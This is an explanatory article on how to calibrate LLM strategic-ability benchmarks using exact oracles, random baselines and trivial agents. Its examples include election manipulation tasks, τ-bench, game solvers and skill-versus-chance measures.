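# Calibrating benchmarks of strategic ability with optimal-action oracles and random baselines

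## Why a strategic score needs an upper and a lower reference

A benchmark of strategic ability is a fixed set of tasks for measuring how well a player chooses when the payoff depends on rules, hidden facts or other players' choices. The tasks can come from elections, card games or board games. The player is now usually a large language model (LLM), a program that reads a text description of the situation and answers with an action, also in text. Software calculates the payoff of each action, and after a few hundred tasks the researchers have a raw score, such as a win rate or a share of successes.

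A raw strategic score is hard to interpret on its own. Calibrating it means computing two more scores on the same tasks. The upper reference is the score that the best possible choices would earn, and the procedure that finds those choices is called an oracle. The lower reference, called the random baseline, is the expected score from choosing at random among the permitted actions.

### A three-candidate election

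An election with three voters is enough to show why a strategic score needs both references. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) uses one as the worked example for a benchmark of strategic voting. Strategic voting means misstating one's preferences on a ballot to get a winner one likes better.

Three voters choose among candidates a, b and c. Each ballot ranks all three, but under plurality rule only the top name receives a point. The candidate with the most points wins, and a tie goes to the tied candidate who comes first alphabetically. The first voter ranks a first, and the second ranks b first. The model sees both ballots, then votes on behalf of the third voter, who likes c best, then b, then a.

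An honest ballot, with c on top, leaves every candidate with one point, and the tie-break elects a, this voter's worst outcome. A ballot with b on top gives b two points and the win. A ballot with a on top elects a outright. No ballot elects c, because c gets at most one point and loses every tie.

A *valid action* is one that the rules permit in the present situation. Here the set $B$ of valid actions consists of the six possible rankings of three candidates. A ballot that lists b twice or leaves out c is not in $B$. The *payoff* $u(q)$ of a ballot $q$ measures how good its outcome is for the voter. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues use the number of candidates whom the voter ranks below the winner, so the payoff is 2 if c is elected, 1 if b is elected and 0 if a is elected. The two rankings with b on top therefore have a payoff of 1, and the other four have a payoff of 0.

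The oracle looks for the highest payoff in the set:

$$u^{*} = \max_{q \in B} u(q) = 1.$$

Note that this is 1 and not 2. The payoff scale goes up to 2, but no ballot gets there, and the oracle's job is to find the best *available* result. The random baseline is the average over all the valid actions:

$$r = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q \in B} u(q) = \frac{2}{6} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Because every payoff in this election is 0 or 1, the same number is also a success rate. A random pick improves on the honest outcome one time in three.

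The *headroom* is the oracle's payoff minus the baseline, $u^{*} - r = 2/3$. It measures how much skill can improve the payoff on a task. The *optimality gap*, or regret, measures how far a particular choice falls short of the oracle's payoff. If the model submits $\hat{q}$, its gap is $u^{*} - u(\hat{q})$, which is zero for a ballot with b on top and 1 for the honest ballot.

A *floor* is a low reference score. The random baseline is one floor, and a simple fixed rule can supply another. The rule "always vote honestly" earns 0 here, which is worse than choosing at random, so the headroom above that floor is 1 instead of 2/3. Because headroom depends on the floor, anyone who reports it has to name the floor too.

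### What "40%" can mean

Suppose someone reports that a model "succeeded in 40% of cases", where success means electing somebody the voter prefers to the candidate who would win if the voter voted honestly. If the cases are a hundred elections like the one above, random picks would succeed in about 33 of them and the oracle in all 100. The model's 40 successes are therefore a poor result and may be due to luck.

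If one ballot changes so that both of the other voters rank a first, candidate a wins whatever the model does. All six rankings earn 0, so the oracle also earns 0 and the headroom is zero. No player can succeed in such an election, so failing in it is not a mistake. If the test includes some of these elections, the same 40 successes can indicate very different levels of ability, depending on how many elections allowed success.

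| Elections, out of 100, in which some ballot helps | Expected successes of a blind pick | Successes of the oracle | A model with 40 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 100 | barely beats the blind pick |
| 60 | 20 | 60 | is halfway between the two |
| 40 | 13 | 40 | could not have done better |

("Halfway" means that its lead over the floor, divided by the headroom, is one half.)

Readers need both references to interpret a score. If they know only that blind picks succeed 20 times, they can tell that the middle model does twice as well as chance, but not whether 60 or 100 successes were possible. A reader who knows only that the oracle gets 100 in the first row may credit the model with two fifths of a perfect performance, when blind picks would have achieved 33 of its 40 successes.

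The voting benchmark of Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues removes the trouble with dead elections by computing its main success rate only over elections where some ballot helps. The oracle then scores 100% by construction. The floor still moves with the voting rule. Blind picks succeed 12.81% of the time under the Borda count, which gives points for every position on the ballot, and 29.93% of the time under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest candidate round by round. A model at 40% would be doing three times as well as chance under the first rule and about a third better than chance under the second. (The 40% is hypothetical. The paper publishes the reference scores and no LLM results.)

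*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), a study of how benchmark scores rise over time, makes the same point about ordinary classification. With two equally common classes, the sensible floor is 50%, since a random classifier scores that much, and defects in the data may put 100% out of reach of even the best hypothetical model. The paper favours going through the benchmarks by hand, which is laborious, and taking floors from trivially simple algorithms and ceilings from a gold standard such as human experts. Both references are easier to find for small strategic tasks. One pass through the six ballots gives them exactly, without consulting an expert.

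### A score without its floor

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in τ-bench, which tests LLM agents (models that can operate software tools) as customer-service staff. τ-bench is not a game, but choosing the right action in its airline tasks requires reasoning about ticket rules. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 35% of those tasks. Zhu and colleagues also ran an agent that returns an empty response every time, and it passed 38%.

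In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The scoring software passes an agent on these tasks if the booking database ends up unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes them. A second trivial agent, which copies the entire database into its answer, scored 40%.

Because the do-nothing agent scores higher, the GPT-4o agent's 35% does not show that it can do about a third of the job. Nor does the comparison show that the GPT-4o agent understands less about airline tickets, since the two may have passed quite different tasks, and an agent that never acts cannot rebook a passenger who is entitled to rebooking. In the retail half of the same benchmark, the do-nothing agent passes only 6% of tasks, so a raw score of 35% there would be much better evidence of competence.

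τ-bench did have an upper reference of a sort. It ships with a reference solution for its tasks, and Zhu and colleagues accept this as an "oracle solver". They use the term more loosely than the definition above: their oracle solver shows that a task can be completed, whereas an oracle in the strict sense also shows that no other action earns more. The missing piece was the floor, and this seems to be the usual pattern. The checklist that Zhu and colleagues drew up asks for an oracle solver, for results from non-AI baselines such as human experts, and for results from trivial agents. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, six satisfied the first item and six the second. Only one, a test of general assistants named GAIA, satisfied the third, and it did so with a search engine that the assessors were willing to count as a trivial agent. That is a thin record for a check that requires no model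 at all.

### The random player as reference and as opponent

Strategic benchmarks use random players in two roles that are easy to confuse. As a reference, a random player replaces the model while the rules, the hidden facts and the other players stay the same, and its expected score is the random baseline. A random player can also be the model's opponent, but this changes the task, including the best action and the baseline.

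Suppose the two other voters in the small election fill in their ballots at random, and the model votes without seeing them. There are nine equally likely combinations of their top choices. A ballot for c now elects c in five of the nine and earns 11/9 on average, against 7/9 for a ballot with b on top and 3/9 for one with a on top. The honest ballot for c, which earned nothing against the original two ballots, is therefore the best choice against random voters. The random baseline also rises, from 1/3 to 7/9. A model that always votes honestly would get the highest possible average in the second test and score below the random baseline in the first, although it behaves identically in both.

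*BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the random player as an opponent. It tests LLMs in eight games against a ladder of conventional game-playing programs from Botzone, an online platform for such programs. Level 0 is a bot that makes random legal moves. A model must win at least half of its games against the bots at one level, excluding draws, to move up to the next.

In a two-player game where the sides swap seats, one random player wins half of its decided games against another, so the random baseline against Level 0, the random bot, is a 50% win rate. The baseline is lower from Level 1 up, because Li and colleagues generally chose the bots so that each level beats the one below it in 70% to 90% of games. A random player would win very few games against Level 3. A model that wins 30% of its games against a strong bot may therefore be much further above chance than one that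 wins 55% against a random bot.

A random opponent has some use as an entry test. Qwen3-7B-Instruct, the smallest model that Li and colleagues tested, followed the rules and produced well-formed moves throughout, yet it remained at Level 0 in five of the eight games. All five flagship models cleared Level 0 in every game, so playing a random opponent cannot measure how good they are beyond that level.

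### Better than whom, and how far from the best

Human players' scores and rankings of models against each other often replace the upper and lower references. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), a set of 46 criteria for judging AI benchmarks, rightly lists the metric's floor and ceiling, the human performance level, and the random performance level as three separate items.

A human baseline is neither the best possible score nor the score of random play. Suppose 60 of 100 people shown the three-candidate election find the best ballot, a vote for b, and a model finds it in 60 of 100 attempts. The model has matched the people, which may be what an employer wants to know, but it has also missed the best ballot 40 times on a problem with six options. If people are bad at a game, a model can beat them by a wide margin and still play it badly.

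Rankings carry even less information about how far models are from random or optimal play. Two models that find the vote for b in 45 and 38 of 100 attempts have the same order and the same seven-point difference as two that find it in 99 and 92, although the first pair is not far from blind picking and the second is nearly perfect. Li and colleagues also raise the practical objections that rankings from tournaments between LLMs depend on which models are in the pool, which makes them a poor record of progress from one generation to the next, and that the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of models.

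Their fixed ladder deals with those objections, since a rung stays where it is when new models appear. In that sense its scores are absolute, unlike a tournament's. But the top rung is only the strongest bot available, and for most of the games nobody has measured how far that bot falls short of the best possible play. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached the top of the ladder in two-player Texas Hold'em, but Li and colleagues concede that strong public bots for that game are scarce, and nobody knows how much better the model could have played. Tic-tac-toe is the exception because it is solved. Perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw, so Li and colleagues count draws there instead of wins. Levels in different games are also not comparable.

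*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) uses small games to measure how far LLMs are from optimal play. Its benchmark, PlyBench, supports random players, conventional algorithms and LLMs. The study tests LLMs on two-player games with no chance or hidden information, where researchers can compute the optimal policy exactly if the game is small enough. It reports that the LLMs fall short of optimal play across models and opponents. A tournament among the same models could not have supported that finding, because a model can win a tournament even if all of them play badly.

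## Computing the best action exactly

The oracle for the three-voter election tried all six ballots. This works whenever there are few valid actions and the rules give each one a single outcome. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues kept the elections in their voting benchmark small for this reason.

### Trying every ballot

Each test case in the benchmark consists of the candidates, a voting rule, a tie-breaking order, the preference ranking assigned to the model, and the other voters' ballots. The model sees all of this in its prompt. The oracle takes the same facts and proceeds as follows:

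1. It builds the honest ballot from the assigned ranking and computes who wins if the model casts it.
2. It takes the valid ballots one at a time, adds each to the other voters' ballots and computes the winner.
3. If the voter prefers that winner to the honest winner, the ballot goes into the set of *profitable* ballots.
4. If the payoff is higher than any so far, the ballot replaces the current set of *optimal* ballots. If it equals the highest so far, the ballot joins the set.
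5. After the last ballot, the oracle returns the honest outcome, both sets and the best payoff.

In the three-voter election with candidates a, b and c, both sets contain the two rankings with b on top. In larger elections they can differ. Suppose the honest ballot elects the voter's fourth choice, some ballots elect the third choice and a few elect the second. All of these dishonest ballots are profitable, but only those that elect the second choice are optimal. If no ballot helps, the profitable set is empty, while the optimal set contains the honest ballot and any other ballot with the same winner.

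The set of valid ballots is finite, and the tie-breaking order guarantees exactly one winner for any combination of ballots. The oracle can therefore compute the real outcome of every valid ballot, without sampling or estimating. A ballot enters the profitable set if and only if it meets the definition, and no better ballot can exist outside the list. The proof assumes that the list of ballots is complete and that the code counts votes according to the stated rule, and a programmer can get either wrong.

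The running time is the number of valid ballots multiplied by the time it takes to count one election. With $m$ candidates there are $m!$ rankings. Approval voting, in which a voter approves any subset of the candidates, has $2^m$ ballots, including the empty one. The largest elections in the benchmark have five candidates, which gives 120 rankings or 32 approval sets. Ten candidates would have 3,628,800 rankings, which is still manageable, and fifteen would have about 1.3 trillion. Controlling several voters at once also takes a lot of computation, because the oracle has to try every combination of their ballots. Three voters ranking five candidates have $120^3 = 1{,}728{,}000$ joint choices.

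### The 600 elections and what the benchmark counts

The benchmark covers plurality, Borda, approval, instant-runoff and Copeland voting. (Copeland's rule compares every pair of candidates and gives one point for a win and half a point for a tie.) Every election has five voters and three, four or five candidates. A generator draws all the voters' preferences uniformly at random and runs the oracle on each election. An election is *manipulable* if at least one profitable ballot exists. For each of the 15 combinations of rule and number of candidates, the generator keeps 20 manipulable elections and 20 that are not manipulable, for a total of 600 elections.

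Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues balanced the set because profitable ballots can be rare in random elections. Without a quota, most of the model calls might go to elections that have none. A balanced set tests whether a model finds profitable ballots and whether it leaves the ballot unchanged when there are none. But the 50% share is artificial, so an average over all 600 elections doesn't estimate how a model would do in elections drawn at random.

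The benchmark defines five main rates:

| Rate | Elections it covers | Responses it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation discovery | manipulable | ballots that elect someone the voter prefers to the honest winner |
| Optimal manipulation | manipulable | ballots that elect the best winner any ballot can achieve |
| Near miss | manipulable | valid dishonest ballots that bring no improvement |
| False manipulation | not manipulable | valid ballots other than the honest one |
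| Invalid generation | all | responses that contain no valid ballot |

In a manipulable election, every response is a discovery, a near miss, an honest ballot or an invalid one, so these four shares add up to 100%. An invalid response receives the payoff of the honest ballot, so it gains nothing but also avoids the loss that a bad dishonest ballot can cause.

Two of the names are somewhat misleading. A "near miss" can be a ballot that elects a worse candidate than an honest ballot would. "False manipulation" includes ballots that make no difference. Under plurality with five candidates, 24 rankings put the voter's true favourite first, and all have the same effect, but the 23 that differ from the honest ballot count as false manipulations. A model that is careless about the lower places would therefore look like one that manipulates without reason. Reporting how often the dishonest ballot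 changed the winner would help separate the two.

In the manipulable elections, the oracle's vote improves the outcome over honest voting by an average of 1.26 places in the voter's ranking, the largest average gain possible. The average ranges from 1.10 places under approval voting to about 1.32 under plurality, Borda and instant-runoff.

The paper plans a run of 9,600 responses from four models under four prompts but reports none, and nobody appears to have published any by early October 2026. The nearest evidence comes from a matching task. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), LLM agents submit preferences to mechanisms that match participants with partners, and some of these mechanisms reward misreporting. That study concludes that fully informed agents can manipulate strategically. Under a mechanism called EADA, however, few agents gained by misreporting, and misreports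 often left them worse off. The study could not establish whether those agents had misunderstood the rules or overthought the strategy. It is weak evidence about voting, but it suggests that attempted and successful manipulation should be counted separately.

### Exact answers without trying everything

An exact oracle can sometimes find the best payoff without checking every action. For instant-runoff voting, the single-winner form of the single transferable vote, *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010) describes an algorithm by Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang that finds every candidate whom one voter can get elected. Its running time grows as $n \cdot 1.62^m$ for $n$ voters and $m$ candidates. For 20 candidates, $1.62^{20}$ is about 15,500, while the number of complete rankings, $20!$, is about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$. The voter's favourite among the electable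 candidates gives the best payoff $u^*$, which is enough to score a model by counting the election with its ballot and comparing the resulting payoff with $u^*$. The random baseline also requires knowing how many ballots elect each candidate.

The problem is NP-hard when the number of candidates has no limit, so no known algorithm is fast on every large election, but hard cases seem to be uncommon. *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009) reports experiments in which it was easy to find a manipulation by a single voter, or to prove that none existed, in almost every election. The paper conjectures that this holds for any election with up to a hundred voters and candidates. If so, the voting benchmark could use far larger elections under this rule and keep its exact oracle.

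**Backward induction** extends exact calculation to games in which the players take turns, see everything and leave nothing to chance. It starts from finished games, whose results are known, and works back to the present position. Take a game of Nim with one stone in one pile and two in another. The players alternately remove any number of stones from a single pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player who faces one pile takes all of it and wins. A player who faces two piles of one stone has to leave a single pile, and loses. In the starting position the right move is therefore to take one stone from the larger pile, which leaves the opponent with two single stones. The other two moves lose. If $V(s)$ is 1 when the player to move can force a win from position $s$ and $-1$ when the opponent can, the rule at each step is

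$$V(s) = \max_{a}\,\bigl[-V(s_a)\bigr],$$

where $s_a$ is the position after move $a$. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and whatever is good for the opponent is bad for the player. This calculation is also called minimax. PlyBench, the benchmark of small games in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, uses it to judge moves in tic-tac-toe and Nim.

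The number of positions in a game limits exact computation of the best action. *GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of eight games, gives this number as 5,478 for tic-tac-toe, about $10^{12}$ for Connect Four and about $10^{28}$ for Othello. A laptop can visit every tic-tac-toe position in moments, but no computer could visit every position of Othello.

**Dynamic programming** solves each situation once and reuses the answer wherever the situation recurs. It can also handle chance, by averaging over what may happen next:

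$$V(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s').$$

Suppose a player can roll a die up to three times, may stop after any roll, and scores the last number rolled. The third roll is worth 3.5 on average, so the player should keep a 4, 5 or 6 on the second roll. With this strategy, having two rolls left is worth 4.25 on average. A player who rolls a 4 first should therefore roll again, even though this leads to a final score below 4 one time in four. Because a good choice can have a bad result, a benchmark with chance events should compare the expected payoffs of actions.

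The same method solves the solitaire version of the dice game Yahtzee. Optimal play scores 254.59 points on average, according to *Yahtzee* (2026), a study of learning methods for the game. The game has at most $7 \times 10^{15}$ possible states, but only about $5.3 \times 10^{8}$ are reachable in the most efficient version of the calculation. The method extends to two players but doesn't scale to more. Because 254.59 is an average, a model that scores 300 in one game has been lucky, and its score doesn't show that the oracle is wrong.

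**Endgame tables** store the results of a backward calculation, so that the oracle can look up a position without searching. Chess programs have long used them for positions with only a few pieces left. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) produced one for the whole of Connect Four. The program first generates all the positions that can occur after each number of moves, then works back from the full board. A position is won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position. If no move does that but some move leads to a draw, the position is drawn, and otherwise it is lost. The program handles whole sets of positions at once in a compressed logical form. It took 47 hours on one processor core with 128 GB of memory, and the resulting table takes up 89.6 GB. Adding one more row makes the task much harder. The 7 × 7 board has about $1.6 \times 10^{14}$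 positions, and just counting them took almost two days.

Whether an exact oracle is practical often depends on how much of the work others have already done. PlyBench doesn't score individual moves in Connect Four, on the grounds that exact optimality isn't easy to compute for a game of that size. But Böck's table, which came out a year earlier, would have supplied the answer for every position.

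**Linear programming** deals with two-player zero-sum games in which both players choose at the same time. One player's gain is the other's loss, and a predictable choice is usually a bad one, so the calculation looks for the best probabilities with which to mix the actions. Suppose two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins 2 if both show heads, wins 1 if both show tails and loses 1 if they differ. If the first player shows heads with probability $p$, the average payoff is $3p - 1$ against heads and $1 - 2p$ against tails. The opponent will choose whichever is lower, so the first player should make the lower one as high as possible. That happens where the two are equal, at $p = 0.4$, with a guaranteed average of 0.2. For a payoff table $A$ with more rows and columns, the problem is

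$$\max_{p,\,v} \; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i A_{ij} \ge v \ \text{ for every } j, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1, \quad p_i \ge 0.$$

Standard software solves this quickly for tables with thousands of rows. But in a game with several moves, each row has to be a complete plan, with a choice for every situation that might arise. Twenty situations with two options each give about a million plans, and forty give about a trillion. More compact formulations grow only with the size of the game tree, but the tree for full-scale poker is still too large. The answer is also a mixture rather than a single best action, so scoring one choice against it requires an assumption about the opponent.

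### Why every tied optimum must count

In the three-voter election, the rankings b, c, a and b, a, c elect the same candidate. If the answer key contained only one of them, a perfect player who picked between them at random would lose credit half the time. Under plurality with five candidates, 24 rankings share each top choice, so such a player could lose credit 23 times out of 24. The voting oracle avoids this by keeping every optimal ranking. PlyBench likewise accepts any move that minimax could have chosen.

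Which moves count as tied depends on the payoff. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024), a study of perfect play in Connect Four and Othello, values Connect Four positions only as a win, a draw or a loss, so a quick win and a slow one are equally good. Its software picks one of the tied moves by a fixed rule, but that does not make the others mistakes. Böck adds a search for the fastest win, and if a benchmark rewards speed, the slower winning moves are errors. In calculations with probabilities, rounding can also make the values of tied moves differ at the fifteenth decimal place, so comparing them requires a small tolerance.

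PlyBench leaves out positions in which all valid actions tie, which excludes every Nim game in which the model moves first. The starting piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 are lost for the first player, who never gets a winning position against an optimal opponent, so all of that player's moves tie. Only the 50 games in which the model moves second can contribute to its score. Each of those can contain at most one counted mistake, because an optimal opponent never gives the win back. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, chose an optimal move in 95.5% of the counted positions. The published confidence interval implies roughly 130 such positions, so the model made about six mistakes and lost about six of the 50 games it could have won, or 12%.

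### Checking the oracle

A wrong oracle produces wrong scores for every model, and those scores may look normal. The first defence is to test the oracle on cases small enough to work by hand, such as the three-voter election. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues ask for hand-verified tests of each voting rule, ties in instant-runoff eliminations and Copeland comparisons, the software that reads the model's answer, and the enumeration.

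Ties deserve special attention because the tie-breaking order can change which ballot is best. If the tie-break in the three-voter election favoured c instead of a, the honest ballot would elect c, the voter's first choice. That ballot's payoff would go from worst to best, and the election would no longer be manipulable. The benchmark therefore treats the tie-breaking order as part of each election and shows it to the model. It also stores the oracle's output with the election, so that a later change to the vote-counting code can't change the right answers without anyone noticing.

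Hand-picked test cases catch only the errors that somebody thought of. A second implementation, written from the rules by another programmer who hasn't seen the first, can catch more. *Ten times eighteen* (2012), a paper on optimal play in a simpler dice game, recounts that Tom Verhoeff and James Glenn independently developed optimal strategies for solitaire Yahtzee around 1999. If two such programs agree on the average score, a shared mistake is unlikely unless both programmers misread the same rule. Böck checked his work against several predecessors. His program reproduced earlier counts of Connect Four positions and an earlier solution of the 6 × 6 board, and his full table agrees with a partial solution published by others. His program and an older one used different numbers of storage nodes for the same positions (95 million against 84 million), presumably because they ordered the variables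 differently, which affects memory use but not the answers.

Every model run provides a further check, because no action can have a higher payoff than an exact oracle's on the same test case and with the same objective. If a model does better, either the code has a bug or the oracle is solving a different problem.

### Where exactness ends

In *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built oracles for several tasks, and three of them show how the guarantee weakens. They study HARP, a method in which a central program coordinates LLM agents with hidden preferences, or personas. The oracles receive the true personas, but HARP doesn't.

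In a public-goods game, the program assigns one of five contribution levels to each of three agents. The oracle tries all $5^3 = 125$ possible assignments and picks the one with the highest total satisfaction, so it is exact in the same sense as the voting oracle. However, the satisfaction scores come from a table that an LLM judge filled in beforehand, with 1,500 entries for each model. The oracle finds the best assignment according to this table, so if the judge scored some personas badly, those errors can affect which assignment it picks.

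The bargaining task, Haggling, also has a short list of actions and exact payoffs, but the difficulty is choosing what the oracle should maximise. One oracle maximises the joint welfare of buyer and seller, but the price only moves money from one to the other. Suppose an item is worth 10 to the buyer and 4 to the seller. Any price between 4 and 10 produces a total gain of 6, so the joint oracle ranks them all equally. If it picks 7, the buyer gains 3. A buyer who bargains the price down to 5 gains 5 and appears to beat the oracle. Shi and colleagues recognised that the joint oracle does not limit what a single player can gain, and repeated the exhaustive search using only the payoff of the player they were scoring. No method exceeds this second oracle, and an improved version of HARP matches it in five of the nine test configurations.

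SOTOPIA-Hard, the third task, consists of open-ended conversations that an LLM judge scores on seven dimensions. Nobody can list all the things a speaker might say, so there is no exact oracle. Shi and colleagues use two substitutes. One gives the model the other speaker's true persona and lets it produce a single conversation. They state that this isn't a strict upper bound, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 it scores 3.294, slightly below the 3.313 of a method without the privileged information.

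The other substitute generates five conversations with the true persona and keeps the one the judge scores highest. With DeepSeek-V3.2 it scores 3.712, well above every ordinary method. This isn't an upper bound, because a sixth conversation might be better than the first five. Selection also inflates the score. If a judge's scores for five equally good conversations varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.36, keeping the highest would add about 0.42 on average, as much as the difference between the two substitutes. Shi and colleagues attribute that difference to both search and judge noise.

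When the best action can't be computed exactly, parts of the problem may still have exact answers. *GAMEBoT*, by Lin and colleagues, splits each decision into two or three smaller questions. In Surround, where two players steer growing lines around a board, a model has to report what lies next to its position, which moves are open and whether each leads to a path of at least ten free cells. A program computes the right answers. GPT-4o scored only 0.52 out of 1 on such questions across the games. Even correct answers don't establish the best move, since two moves can both be safe while only one traps the opponent.

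### Engines and search as approximate oracles

For large games, the usual substitute for exact computation is a strong program. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself, as its upper reference and random legal moves as its lower one. Leela is far stronger than a useful comparison with LLMs requires, but nobody has solved chess, and Leela's move isn't always the best.

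For Connect Four, PlyBench uses Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a position by playing random games from it, 5,000 in this case. PlyBench notes that the search makes occasional mistakes. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each lost all ten of their games against it, after about ten moves of their own on average. These results show that the models play worse than an imperfect program, but not how many bad moves the models made or how far either side fell short of perfect play.

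The error an approximate oracle introduces depends on whether it returns a true payoff or an estimate. Some searches find an action and then compute its true payoff, as one could by testing 1,000 random ballots in an election with fifteen candidates. The best payoff found is then at most $u^*$, so a model's real optimality gap is at least as large as the measured one, and a model may legitimately beat the reference. A chess engine's evaluation of a position is an estimate that can be too high or too low, so any gap calculated from it can also be wrong in either direction.

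Sometimes the rules also give an upper bound on $u^*$. In the three-voter election, payoffs can't exceed 2, so a search that had found only a payoff of 1 would show that $u^*$ lies between 1 and 2. The width of that interval measures the uncertainty the search has left. Another option is to test the approximate oracle on cases where an exact one exists. With Böck's table for Connect Four, one can let the tree search choose moves in a few thousand positions and count how often it turns a win into a draw or a loss.

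## Matching the oracle's information to the model's

In the voting benchmark, the oracle and the model were given the same facts, and the result of casting each ballot was certain. Few strategic tasks are like this. A card player can't see the other hands, and a shopkeeper doesn't know next month's demand. In such tasks, "the best action" can mean the one that turns out best or the one a sensible player would have chosen beforehand, and these are often different.

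### Three upper references for one coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a correct guess earns one point. A player who picks a side at random averages 0.5 points, since $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.5$. A player who knows the bias and always says heads averages 0.7, and nobody can do better on average without seeing the flip. A player who sees the flip in advance scores 1.0.

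A model that always says heads has $(0.7 - 0.5)/(0.7 - 0.5) = 100\%$ of the attainable skill if the upper reference is the best informed guess, and $(0.7 - 0.5)/(1.0 - 0.5) = 40\%$ if it is the clairvoyant. The model plays perfectly in both cases. The 40% makes it look mediocre, but no amount of reasoning could earn the other 60%.

The two references differ in when the player chooses. Let $s$ be the hidden fact, $o$ whatever the player observes, and $u(a,s)$ the payoff of action $a$. Then

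$$U_{\text{clairvoyant}} = \mathbb{E}_s\bigl[\max_a u(a,s)\bigr], \qquad U_{\text{fair}} = \mathbb{E}_o\bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid o]\bigr].$$

The clairvoyant picks the best action for each $s$. A *fair oracle* has only the model's observations, so it must pick one action for all the values of $s$ that fit them. On average, it can't do better than the clairvoyant.

Now suppose the player isn't told about the bias, has seen one earlier flip, and has no reason to expect heads rather than tails. The best guess is then to repeat the last outcome, which is right with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. After three earlier flips, guessing the more common outcome is right about 61% of the time. A *known-model oracle* has the true probabilities but not the outcomes, so it still scores 0.7.

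| Upper reference | Knows the bias | Sees the next flip | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair oracle after one earlier flip, bias secret | no | no | 0.58 |
| Known-model oracle | yes | no | 0.70 |
| Clairvoyant | yes | yes | 1.00 |

The known-model oracle is a fair reference if the model being tested also knows the coin's bias. If the bias is hidden from the model, a perfect learner that has seen one flip scores only $0.08/0.2 = 40\%$ against the upper reference of 0.7. Matching the oracle's information to the model's therefore requires checking that both have the same probabilities as well as the same observations.

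### Beginners, optimal players and fictive players

The clairvoyant player has a proper use in measuring how much of a game's result depends on luck. The Dutch Gaming Act requires a licence for games with money prizes if the participants generally lack a predominant influence on their chances of winning. Peter Borm and Ben van der Genugten developed a measure of that influence around 2000. Dreef (2005), in *Skill and Strategy in Games*, restates and modifies it. The measure compares the expected results of these players:

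- A *beginner* has only just learnt the rules and plays a simple, naive strategy. The expected result is $U^0$.
- An *optimal player* has mastered the game and gets the highest expected result possible without extra information, $U^m$.
- A *fictive player* knows the chance outcomes in advance but can't change them, and gets $U^f$.

The *learning effect* is $U^m - U^0$, and the *random effect* is $U^f - U^m$. The relative skill of the game is

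$$RS = \frac{\text{learning effect}}{\text{learning effect} + \text{random effect}} = \frac{U^m - U^0}{U^f - U^0}.$$

$RS$ ranges from 0 for a pure game of chance to 1 for a pure game of skill. If a beginner guesses the coin at random and the bias is public, the learning effect is 0.2, the random effect is 0.3, and $RS = 0.4$. This is the same 40% as before, because $RS$ is the optimal player's position between the beginner and the clairvoyant. Dividing a model's score on the clairvoyant scale by $RS$ therefore gives its score on the informed scale, if both scales use the same floor.

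A beginner doesn't have to be modelled as choosing at random. Dreef considers random choice reasonable for a game like roulette, once the obviously stupid strategies are removed, but not for poker, where even a newcomer won't treat all 2,598,960 possible hands alike. For such games, he suggests observing real beginners or asking a gambling expert. How the beginner is modelled can change how a game is classified. A beginner who hears that the coin favours heads would probably say heads every time, which makes the learning effect zero and the coin game one of pure chance.

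Dreef calculates the measure for Grand Prix Manager 2003, an online game whose participants spent a budget of €100 million on Formula One drivers and car parts and earned points from the season's sixteen races. The beginners are the bottom 5% of the 10,566 participants and averaged 3,367 points. The top ten, with 6,721 points, stand in for the optimal player. Dreef estimates that a fictive player who knew every race result would have scored 7,635. The relative skill is $3{,}354/4{,}268 = 0.786$.

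But participants played for prizes, and in euros the same players have expected results of 0, 47.70 and 1,161.20, which gives a relative skill of 0.041. Few participants won anything, and luck largely decided which of the many good players did. Dutch case law puts the border between games of chance and games of skill between 0.05 and 0.15, so Dreef classifies the game as one of chance. The point-based figure is rough because the fictive player's score could be anywhere between 7,348 and 8,783, which gives a relative skill between 0.619 and 0.843. The top ten also had some luck, which probably makes the learning effect too large.

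Whether a game counts as skill or chance can depend on what the fictive player knows. In matching pennies, two players each cover a coin, and one of them wins if the same side is up on both. In the original measure, the fictive player knows only the outcomes of external chance events, such as the deal of the cards. Matching pennies has no such events, so the random effect is 0 and the game counts as pure skill. In Dreef's version, the fictive player also sees the result of the opponent's random choice and so wins every time. The random effect is then 1 and the learning effect is 0, so the game counts as pure chance.

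The calculation gets harder as games get larger. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2017), in *Measuring Skill and Chance in Games*, consider it usable only for simplified poker. They instead measure the spread of players' Elo ratings, which predict from past results how often one player beats another. They find that poker involves about as much skill as chess would if coin flips decided three games out of four. This method needs no oracle, but it measures differences among existing players, so the ratings will hardly spread if everybody plays a difficult game equally badly.

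### A fair oracle for 26 weeks of orders

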